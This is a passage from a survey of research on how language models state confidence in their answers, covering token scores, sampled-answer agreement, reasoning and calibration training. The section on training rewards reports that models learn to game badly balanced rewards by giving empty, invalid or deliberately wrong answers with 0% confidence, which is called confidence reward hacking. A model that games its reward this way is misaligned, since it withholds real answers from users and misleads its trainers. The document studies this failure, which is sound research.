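- The user's message contains only the question, and the reply starts with "Answer:".
- The user's message is the full confidence prompt, and the reply starts with "Guess:", as it did when the model produced the answer.

In the first context, the ECEs of the stated confidence and the token score differed by 0.304 on average over the 20 combinations. Switching to the confidence prompt changed this gap by 0.287 on average. The AUROC gap was originally 0.145, and the switch changed it by 0.189. The switch clearly reversed which score had the better ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations, and which had the better AUROC in 8.

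The answers were identical throughout, but their average token score rose from 0.149 with the bare question to 0.732 with the confidence prompt. The token score was usually too low with the bare question and always too high with the confidence prompt. It also ranked the answers differently, and its average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so it looked better than the token score only when that score came from the bare question. In four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, the shift was at least as large.

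Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. The request for a probability had almost no effect on how the token score ranked answers. The instruction probably mattered because a chat model normally replies to a bare question with a sentence, so a reply that begins with "Paris" is improbable however well the model knows the capital of France.

The stated number never changed in this experiment, so we can't tell from the 0.287 whether it referred to the answer. The result does make it harder to claim that the number reports the model's own probability for its answer, because the same model gave the same answers an average probability of 0.15 or 0.73 depending on the preceding text. Anyone who thinks "80%" refers to a token probability needs to specify which one. The natural choice is the probability in the context where the model wrote the answer, but that is an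 extra assumption, and a different choice could substantially change the measured correlation between stated confidence and token probability.

### Swapping the answer

In a further test, Kim and Kang wrote an answer they chose after "Guess:" and let the model add only the probability. The prompt didn't indicate where the answer came from. If the number is about the answer, changing only the answer should change the number. In the World Cup example, it should be 80% after "Uruguay" and 10% after "West Indies".

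The changes were much smaller than that. In this table, the reference answer is the standard form given in the test's answer key, and the wrong answers from other models are ones those models actually gave to the same question.

| Comparison on the same question | Difference in average stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Reference answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
| The same, where the test itself lists the answer as wrong | +0.083 |
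| Reference answer minus another correct form of it (trivia only) | +0.114 |
| Model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Reference answer minus the model's own wrong answer | −0.008 |

The right answer's confidence rating was on average only 0.056 higher than that of a plausible wrong answer. The two ratings were identical in 46% of the pairs, and the wrong answer's rating was higher in 22%.

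On the literal reading, the difficulty of the questions explains well why the difference was small. The models had answered only about 24% of them correctly, and someone who can't tell which of two answers is right should give them similar probabilities. But difficulty doesn't explain why both numbers were so high. The plausible wrong answers got 0.761 on average, so a wrong answer and the right one together got nearly 1.6, although at most one of them could be correct. A model that rated each answer and couldn't tell which was right should have given at least one of them 50% or less.

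On questions the model had answered wrongly, it gave the reference answer 0.036 more confidence than the other model's wrong answer. Together with the overall figure, this implies a difference of about 0.11 on questions it had answered correctly. Knowing the answer seems to help, but even a model that has just got a question right gives a plausible wrong answer nearly as much confidence as the correct one.

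A model's stated confidence changes with the answer it is rating, so it can't be only a rating of the model's knowledge, like P(IK). When Kim and Kang had no plausible wrong answer to use, they supplied the correct answer to another, randomly chosen question. The models' average confidence in these answers was just 0.183. Most of these questions were fairly easy, so ignorance of the subject can't explain the low number. The models' confidence depended much more on whether an answer suited the question than on which of several suitable answers was right.

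This helps to put in proportion a stronger claim from *ADVICE* by Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), who argue that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer and that this is a main cause of overconfidence. They sampled up to 30 answers per question from two small chat models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. After each answer, they computed the probability the model gave to each possible confidence rating, for example from 0 to 9. They then compared these probability distributions for every pair of answers to the same question. The differences clustered near zero, with a long tail of larger ones. Attention measurements also suggested that the answer influenced the rating less than the question did.

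A difference near zero isn't always a fault. Two sampled answers can mean the same thing in different words, and so should get the same confidence, and two wrong answers could both deserve a low one. All the answers came from the model itself, so most were probably the right kind of answer. The result fits with Kim and Kang's small differences between plausible answers, but their 0.183 for unsuitable answers suggests that "nearly independent" is too strong as a general description.

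Seo and colleagues also trained the models to give different confidence ratings to a right and a wrong answer to the same trivia question. This training raised Gemma's AUROC on trivia from 0.53 to 0.77, whereas instructing it to consider its answer had raised it only to 0.54. The model could evidently learn to use information about the answer that its usual confidence ratings did not reflect.

### The form of the answer and its apparent author

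The third row of the table may be the hardest to reconcile with the literal reading. Many trivia answers have several acceptable forms, such as "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens". Replacing the standard form with another correct one lowered the stated confidence by 0.114 on average, and by 0.152 where the two forms really differed. On the same questions, replacing the standard form with a wrong answer lowered it by only 0.074. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form as the correct answer, wrong answers got slightly higher confidence than right ones.

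The standard form matched the wording of the model's own correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative. This suggests the model gives an answer higher confidence if it looks like something the model would have written. The model also gave its own wrong answers about as much confidence as the correct ones, which fits this explanation.

A model's confidence also changes if the conversation presents an answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They went through the options one at a time, presenting each either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. The models' stated percentages were 18 points higher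 on average when the option appeared as their own reply. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model, and it was 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. (The wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer".)

Whether option B is correct doesn't depend on who chose it, but having chosen an answer can be evidence for it. A student whose notes show that she picked B yesterday might reasonably trust B more, assuming she had a reason. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that, similarly, the model's confidence in an answer is higher because the model would otherwise have produced a different one. In the experiment, this inference would be sensible but rest on a false premise, since the researchers had filled in all four options themselves. The number could then be about the answer in both cases, and only the apparent evidence would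 differ.

But the totals are hard to explain this way. Exactly one of the four options is correct, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. When the options were presented as the model's own answers, the totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Even when the options were in the user's message, the totals averaged between 135% and 243%. Ratings of the model's knowledge wouldn't have to add up to 100%, because the model can give "I know this one" a probability of 80% whichever option it is shown.

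Wang and Stengel-Eskin offer another explanation, which they call suggestibility. When a model is uncertain, it may rely on the prompt and become more willing to accept a claim just because the prompt mentions it. In their example, a model gives 90% to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 90% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Mentioning each year may have raised the probability the model stated for it.

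Confidence can depend on the wording of the prompt as well as the wording of the answer. Xia and colleagues tested five ways of measuring confidence, including stated confidence and P(True), on nine models. Even well-calibrated methods could give the same answer different confidence when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning, or fail to distinguish a change in meaning from a change in wording.

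### Differences between models

Much of this evidence comes from small models, and larger ones might rate their answers better. Lee (2026) tested more capable models in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, with mixed results. The test used three short exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Six models, five at or near the frontier in mid-2026 plus the older GPT-4o, had to match each answer to its writer and give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match.

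With no further information about the texts, Claude Fable 5 made 94% of the matches correctly and stated an average confidence of 67%. DeepSeek V4 got 23% right, below the 33% expected from guessing, and stated an average confidence of 88%. Across the four versions of the matching task, the models' average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%. Within each model, confidence was only weakly related to correctness. Correlations ranged from −0.27 for GPT-4o to +0.12 for Claude Fable 5, the only clearly positive one. Lee concludes that stated confidence predicted which model had produced it much better than it predicted whether the match was correct.

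The study used the same three texts every time, and they were deliberately misleading, because the youngest writer was the most formal. With so few texts, difficulty varied little, so a model that did poorly here might still be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones in an ordinary test. The differences between models are harder to explain by the choice of texts, since all six were given the same ones. Because of these differences, a stated confidence of 88% from one model can deserve far less trust than 67% from another.

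### A poor thermometer

Someone could accept all of these findings and still hold that stated confidence is about the answer. Suppose a thermometer rises by one degree when the room warms by ten, and also reads several degrees too high. It is a bad thermometer, but its readings are still about temperature. Similarly, a difference of 0.056 between right and wrong answers might mean only that models rate answers badly, not that they rate something else. Totals above 100% and differences between models would then be like errors in a thermometer's zero point.

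This reply can also account for the effect of wording. A person who knows Mark Twain only by his pen name will be less sure of the answer "Samuel Clemens", but her lower rating is still a judgment of whether that answer is right, based on poor evidence.

But other views can use the same reply. Kim and Kang's models gave an average confidence of 0.913 to their own correct answers and 0.813 to their own wrong ones. That difference could come from rating the answers or from recognising which questions the model knows about, so someone who thinks the number is about the model's knowledge could call it a poor gauge of that knowledge. A weak signal usually varies with several things, and we can't tell from its weakness which of them it is about.

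There are two reasons to think the stated confidence refers to the answer rather than to the model's own knowledge. The prompt specifies the probability that the guess is correct, and the number falls to 0.183 for unsuitable answers, which a measure of the model's knowledge shouldn't do. The prompt is the better reason, because the number could also fall if it measured how suitable an answer looks.

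But the scale printed on an instrument doesn't determine what the instrument responds to, as with the thermometer on the sunny wall. Stated confidence seems similar when the answers are all plausible, at least in the small models that researchers have tested most closely. It is reasonable to read "0.80" after a guess as a claim about that guess. If the same model gives 0.75 to a rival answer, though, the difference is weak evidence that the first answer is better, and it could easily come from how the two answers were written.

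## Counting how often sampled answers agree

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking for it, by sampling many answers to the same question and calculating how often a given answer appears. This frequency is an obvious candidate for what the model's stated confidence refers to.

Grouping sampled answers by meaning comes from work on semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and others used it to detect false answers. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. If the groups contain shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ of the samples, the semantic entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. It is zero when all the samples agree and grows as they spread out. For the World Cup question, with shares of 0.70, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, it is about 0.94 (using natural logarithms), compared with 1.39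 for four equal groups. Unlike a stated confidence, which applies to one answer, semantic entropy describes the spread of all the sampled answers to a question.

### From strings to meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues used the same kind of grouping to get a confidence for a single answer. They showed a model five worked examples and a question, and sampled 50 answers at temperature 1. A second language model shortened each answer, so that "The capital of France is Paris" became "Paris", and judged which shortened answers meant the same thing. Simple text matching was enough for answers that were bare numbers.

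The share of the 50 answers in each group estimates the probability that the model's answer will have that meaning. In symbols, if the model gives the string $z$ a probability $p(z \mid x)$ after the question $x$, group $k$ has probability

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \text{ in group } k} p(z \mid x).$$

The semantic confidence is the share of the largest group, $s(x) = \max_k \pi_x(k)$. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if this confidence meets the usual definition of calibration:

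$$\Pr(\text{largest group is correct} \mid s(x) = p) = p.$$

The largest group doesn't always contain the greedy answer. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30, "Canberra" 0.25, "It's Canberra" 0.18 and "The capital is Canberra" 0.12, and various other replies share the remaining 0.15. The greedy answer is "Sydney", because that is the most probable way to begin. But the probabilities of the three replies that mean Canberra add up to 0.55, so Canberra is the largest group.

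If this model replies "Sydney" and adds a percentage, it could report either of two figures for agreement. One is 30%, the share of samples that agree with its answer. The other is its semantic confidence, 55%, but that figure applies to an answer it didn't give, so "Sydney, 55%" would badly mislead the user. The sample frequency of the answer the model gave is therefore the more sensible candidate for a stated confidence.

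### A fact about the model

Now suppose another model answers "Sydney" in 95 of 100 samples. The answer is wrong, but the measured sample frequency of 95% is correct. That frequency is a fact about the model and the temperature setting, which the user can often change. The frequency becomes evidence about Australia only if we know how often the model is right when its samples agree this strongly.

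If the model is calibrated, it is right on 95% of the questions where 95% of its samples agree. Someone who knew nothing about Australia could then reasonably be 95% confident in Sydney, even though this is one of the 5% of questions the model gets wrong. If the model is right on only 60% of those questions, the same level of agreement supports only 60% confidence.

A model's sampled answers sometimes all agree on a wrong answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three more samples. All three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These numbers are very small, but it isn't surprising that a misconception learned in training would appear in every sample.

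### Why training might calibrate the frequency

A base model has been trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant. Its training scores each token separately and never the meaning of a whole answer, so it isn't obvious why its sample frequencies should match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the match is a by-product of learning to predict text well.

Suppose a base model is miscalibrated, so that on questions where its largest group has 70% of the probability, that group is right only 60% of the time. We could multiply the probability of every string in the largest group by 6/7 and the probability of every other string by 4/3. The totals would become 60% and 40%, and different wordings of the same answer would keep their relative probabilities.

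The training loss on a question is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. For the 60% of questions where the largest group is right, the reweighting raises the loss by $\log(7/6)$, or 0.154. For the other 40%, it lowers the loss by $\log(4/3)$, or 0.288. The average change is

$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023.$$

The reweighted model therefore predicts text better. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that, for any model and any way of grouping answers, the model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such reweighting, based on the size of the largest group, would lower its loss.

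The rest of the argument relies partly on the conjecture that training finds every such improvement the model could easily learn. This is plausible, because developers closely watch the loss on fresh text and stop training before it rises, but nobody has proved it for real language models. The nearest theorem, by Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues, covers idealised training that finds the lowest loss within a family of networks.

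It also has to be easy for the model to learn the reweighting. A model writes one token at a time, so it can't directly change the probability of a finished answer. It has to adjust each token according to where that token is likely to lead. Let $g$ be the chance that, after a given first token, the answer will end up in the largest group. In the example above, the model would need to multiply that token's probability by

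$$1 - \tfrac{5}{14}\,g$$

and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A first word that commits the model to the largest group ($g = 1$) loses a seventh of its probability, and one that rules that group out ($g = 0$) gains a third. A word like "The", which might leave the chance at 70%, keeps the probability it had. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make these adjustments at every token if it had the values of $g$. They don't prove that training would produce such a circuit.

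The model therefore needs some information about what its answer will be before it starts writing it, but not about whether that answer will be correct. The full conjecture is that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it could easily learn to predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone.

The questions must also resemble the model's training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say that TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, doesn't meet this condition, so miscalibration there wouldn't contradict their claim. This is a large exception for anyone who wants to use an answer's frequency to judge whether it's true. If most web pages give the popular wrong answer, a model can lower its loss by repeating it, and 95% agreement among its answers would then reflect how common the answer is on the web more than whether it's correct.

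### Base models and chat models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on trivia questions, SimpleQA, school mathematics and competition mathematics. The models answered in a word or short phrase, in one sentence, or, for mathematics only, after reasoning step by step (chain of thought).

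Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments. It made little difference whether they answered in a word or a sentence, and models with under a billion parameters could be as well calibrated as much larger ones. The other combinations of model type and answering style were much less reliable. The table gives the calibration error, a smoothed form of ECE, for three sizes of Qwen3 on competition mathematics. "Chat" means the version trained further as an assistant.

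| Parameters | Base, short answer | Base, one sentence | Base, chain of thought | Chat, short answer | Chat, one sentence | Chat, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error above 0.9 is possible only if nearly all the samples agree and nearly all the agreed answers are wrong. An error this extreme may partly reflect a problem with the format of the chat models' short answers. But even with one-sentence answers, the chat models' errors were at least 16 times as large as the base models'.

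The further training, called instruction tuning, comes in several forms. In one, the model learns to imitate good example replies with the same kind of loss as before, so the theory still predicts calibration. Other methods reward the model for replies that are correct or that people prefer, which can make it overconfident. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. A model that samples them in those proportions is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, while one that always gives the first is right 60%. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the first answer's sample frequency towards 100%, although its chance of being right is still 60%.

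Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the results fit this explanation. The base version and the version trained only on example replies were better calibrated than the version also trained on preferences between replies.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern, though they don't all attribute it to the same kind of training. *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence of overconfidence after instruction tuning as well as after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people like. *SupportCal* (2026) found that base models were generally better calibrated than their tuned versions on medical questions. The pattern also appears when researchers ask models for their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this in three ways and found that tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models, with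 or without the chat format.

However, tuned models may still contain a usable confidence signal that they fail to express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in base models that is linked to confidence, and used it to raise or lower the percentages that the tuned versions wrote.

Chain of thought interferes with calibration for another reason. A model that has to work through a hard problem usually can't predict its final answer before it starts, so the conjecture's condition fails. On school mathematics, the most common answer from base models was nearly always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%, so these models were underconfident. Chat models that reasoned were also underconfident on school mathematics but overconfident on competition mathematics. The experiment didn't include factual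 questions, so it isn't clear whether chain of thought would have the same effect on them.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the conjecture more directly, using five Qwen2.5 base models on school mathematics. They trained a small add-on for each model to predict, from the question alone, the final answers that the model would give. This resembles the training for P(IK), except that the target is the model's own answers, whether right or wrong. When the add-on predicted the answers well, the model was also well calibrated. But there were only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and all but one of the poorly predicted ones used chain of thought. The exception, the smallest model answering in sentences, was also poorly calibrated, which fits the conjecture but is only one case.

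These results mean that sample frequencies are most trustworthy in base models, which few people use directly. A chat model whose stated confidence exactly matched its sample frequencies would often be overconfident.

### Can a model report its own frequency?

A base model can often learn to predict its own answers, but a chat model may not use this ability when someone asks for a percentage, and small ones often don't seem to. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which tries to train a model to state how often its sampled answers agree, reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

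In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared sample agreement with confidence expressed in words. They took replies from 16 models, rated how decisively each claim was worded, and checked what share of 20 further samples supported it. If a model states a claim with a decisiveness of 0.9 and only half the samples support it, the mismatch is 0.4. The models' wording mostly failed to match their samples, and asking them to express uncertainty helped only a little. Prompts that encouraged them to reflect on their own confidence worked much better, with improvements of up to 61%, so the models may have some access to the relevant information. Some methods for making confidence fit accuracy made it fit the samples less well, so getting a model to state its chance of being right is evidently a different task from getting it to state its sample frequency.

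A single percentage might be too crude to show the information a model has about its own answers, so Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked models to describe all the answers they might give and how likely each was. Ideally, a model might reply that it is 75% sure of Paris but that Toulouse and Marseille are also possible.

The SelfReflect measure scores a description by taking a new sample from the model and hiding one of its words. A second model then predicts the word twice, once after reading the description and once after reading 50 real samples. The score is lower when the two predictions are closer, so a lower score means a better description. The table shows some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000.

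| Model | Greedy answer alone | Description | Description after reasoning | Summary of 20 real samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 96 | – | 108 | 90 |

All four models did worse when they tried to describe their answers than when they just gave the greedy answer, which mentions no alternatives. Some smaller models' descriptions beat the greedy answer, but only slightly. The greedy answer is hard to beat because it is a perfect description whenever a model gives the same answer every time, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half the questions. When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned first, it listed several possible answers on 36% of the questions even though its samples for those questions contained only one.

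The last column shows that the models could write a good description once they had real samples to read. In a single reply, though, they couldn't work out what their samples would be.

### Reasoning as a kind of sampling

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, are more optimistic about reasoning. They studied the DeepSeek model in the last row of the table, a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1. They gave it 270 questions, mostly trivia and mathematics, and asked for an answer and a percentage for each. If the model stopped reasoning too early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

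When the model answered immediately, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this rose to 0.85, close to the 0.88 for semantic entropy with ten samples. Some of the improvement may have come from changes in the answers, since reasoning made the model much more accurate at mathematics. But on factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, while AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

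Podolak and Verma then had GPT-4o-mini read only DeepSeek's reasoning and estimate which answer DeepSeek would give. The entropy of these estimates had an AUROC of 0.841 for detecting DeepSeek's errors, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own percentages. They conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence that it can read out directly. Its percentage becomes informative only when it has explored alternatives in writing, much as researchers explore them by sampling. The percentage might then be little more than a summary of those alternatives.

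The improvement with reasoning is large, but this explanation seems too strong. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57. Two sets of scores can be equally good at detecting errors and still differ on many individual answers, so the reader's success doesn't show that it had recovered DeepSeek's number. The instructions also told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned. In one example, it wrote that its confidence was high because it had heard of the museum in connection with Cambridge. A reader could use remarks like this without counting alternatives. Without any reasoning, the AUROC on factual questions was 0.66, which is poor but suggests that the model had some information about its accuracy before it explored anything.

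In Kirchhof and colleagues' results for the same model, a description written after reasoning fitted the model's real samples worse than the greedy answer did. This is a further problem, because the description should fit well if reasoning works like sampling. A likely reason for the poor fit is that people and models often mention an alternative in order to reject it. A model that considers Oxford, remembers that Oxford's big museum is the Ashmolean and settles on Cambridge might answer Cambridge in every sample. Finding a reason to reject Oxford could improve its confidence, but counting the cities it mentioned would not show this.

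### Two signals

If stated confidence were just a noisy report of sample frequency, it should add little to a direct count of the samples. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 sets of questions. They measured the AUROC of three scores for the most common answer: its average stated confidence, its share of the samples, and the average of the two.

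| Subject | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

In all three subjects, combining stated confidence with agreement across two samples did better than using either signal alone with eight samples. Eight samples give only a rough estimate of a frequency, so part of the benefit could come from reducing noise. But if both signals were estimates of the same frequency, this result would be surprising. Stated confidence probably contains information about correctness that agreement lacks.

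Meyer and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for their two models, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra samples. But three samples are too few to measure agreement well, and the two models made only 17 errors in total.

Instruction tuning can widen the gap between what a model states and how it samples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined tasks such as reproducing the range of answers that people give to a survey. When the tuned models answered one reply at a time, they kept giving the same answer, even at other temperatures. When asked once to describe how people's answers were distributed, they were quite accurate, with less than half the error of their sampled answers when both were compared with the survey data. Such a model could correctly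 state that 70% of people would choose an option that it chooses itself every time, but that 70% would be wrong as a report of its own samples.

Even a model that did consult its samples wouldn't necessarily be making a claim about them. It could use them as evidence, as Gigerenzer's students could use the football cue. For example, a model might draft ten answers, count eight that give Canberra, and write "Canberra, 80%". The 80% could still be its estimate of the chance that Canberra is the capital. One could test this by telling the model that its answer is right more than 80% of the time when eight of its ten drafts agree. The number should then go up if it is about Canberra and stay at 80% if it is about the drafts.

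## Confidence trained against a score

A chat model's stated percentages loosely track several things at once. Developers could train a model until its percentages track one chosen quantity, but the percentages might still not refer to that quantity. Researchers have tried several quantities as training targets, and on some questions their values differ widely.

### Accuracy on a type of problem

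Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They wanted the stated confidence to refer to the claim rather than its wording.

They sorted the problems into narrow types by operation, number of digits and format. For each type in the training set, they collected GPT-3's answers to 100 problems and labelled every answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type right, all its answers of that type were labelled "30%", including the correct ones. GPT-3 then learned to write these labels after its answers, which stayed fixed.

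The training problems all involved addition or subtraction. One test used multiplication and division, and another used questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Source of confidence | Many right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
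| Probability of "True" after the answer, also trained | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated percentages did much better than the alternatives on questions with many right answers, but no better than a fixed number on multiplication and division. Even on the questions with many right answers, the percentages were too low. Lin and colleagues attribute this underconfidence to the difference in GPT-3's median accuracy, which was 65% on those questions and 21% on the training problems.

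The labels also use problems of the same type as their reference class. As Lin and colleagues point out, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. The label would be absurd for that answer, even though it is right for the type. Similarly, if a type contains two problems and GPT-3 gets one right, both answers get the label 50%. If the model could already write 100% after the right answer and 0% after the wrong one, training would push it away from those perfect judgments. Something like this did happen. After about 2,700 examples, GPT-3's stated confidence kept getting closer to the labels, but its squared error on individual answers stopped improving or got worse, so the researchers ended the training there.

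### Squared error as a reward

Scoring each answer separately avoids having to choose a reference class in advance. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is correct, given the information the model uses, and let $q$ be the confidence it states. The squared error is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. If $p$ is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.16 for stating 80% and 0.20 for stating 100%.

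The value of $p$ depends on the information the model uses. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the main work on this kind of training, notes that once a model has written its answer, the objective probability that it is correct is either 0 or 1. Only a predictor with limited information or computing power has a $p$ in between. If the model can recognise only the type of problem, its best $q$ is its accuracy on that type, as in GPT-3's labels. If it can also tell which of the two problems it got right, it can cut its average squared error from 0.25 to zero. So the model scores better with a narrower reference class whenever it can find a useful one, but a good score doesn't show which class it found.

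Squared error alone is a bad reward for a model that also chooses the answer. When $q = p$, the expected error is $p(1-p)$, which is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. In the World Cup example, "Uruguay, 80%" has an expected error of 0.16, while "Atlantis, 0%" has an expected error of zero. When Damani and colleagues used this reward for a model's whole reply, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and both its accuracy and its ECE fell to zero.

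Their own method, RLCR, gives the model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error. The expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

A model that states $q = p$ therefore has an expected reward of $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's chance of being right. "Uruguay, 80%" has an expected reward of 0.64, compared with 0.60 for "Uruguay, 100%", 0.01 for "West Indies, 10%" and zero for "Atlantis, 0%".

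The balance between the two parts matters. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. On questions that hard, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They worked out which rewards allow it and found that, under those rewards, models trained on realistic questions sometimes do it selectively.

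The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has the same weakness. Even with a point for correctness, an answer with honestly stated confidence has a negative expected reward when $p$ is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model saw at most five draws from a five-way lottery and had to guess the next one. Trained with the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. Trained with squared error, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not learn to give invalid answers in this way.

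### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other question sets.

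| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model to rate the answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

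RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The prompt also included an instruction to analyse uncertainty before giving a number, but this analysis explains only a small part of the gain. Without it, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.09, while adding it to the model trained for correctness alone lowered that model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also helped two other models, although for Qwen3 8B the ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

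The ECE on unfamiliar questions averaged 0.21 but varied widely. It was 0.06 on trivia, 0.30 on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), where the model got 91% right, and 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right. With accuracies that extreme, most of the error must be underconfidence on CommonsenseQA and overconfidence on SimpleQA. The model got 44% right on new questions like those it had trained on, so it may have carried over a moderate level of confidence, much as GPT-3 carried over a low one. This can't be the whole explanation, because a version trained on mathematics got 69% right on its own kind of problem and was about as underconfident on CommonsenseQA.

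RLCR also seems to have made the model's stated confidence depend more on its answer. Damani and colleagues had the model rate one solution 16 times, then had it write and rate 16 new solutions to the same question. Its confidence varied more across the new solutions than across the repeated ratings, which would not be expected if it were rating only the question. They also added up the confidence it gave to different answers to one question. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, as they should be. On unfamiliar questions they were often above 100%, though closer to it than without RLCR.

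However, both the reward and $p$ depend on an answer key. One HotpotQA question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with the relevant paragraphs missing. The model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The key's answer was "Lithuanian-born French", and the test required an exact match, so "French" counted as wrong. This training rewards the model for estimating its chance of matching the key, which can be well below the chance that a reasonable person would accept its answer.

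Later work extends the method beyond one number for one answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states about its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR to train models to reason about a distribution of answers.

### Sampled answers as the target

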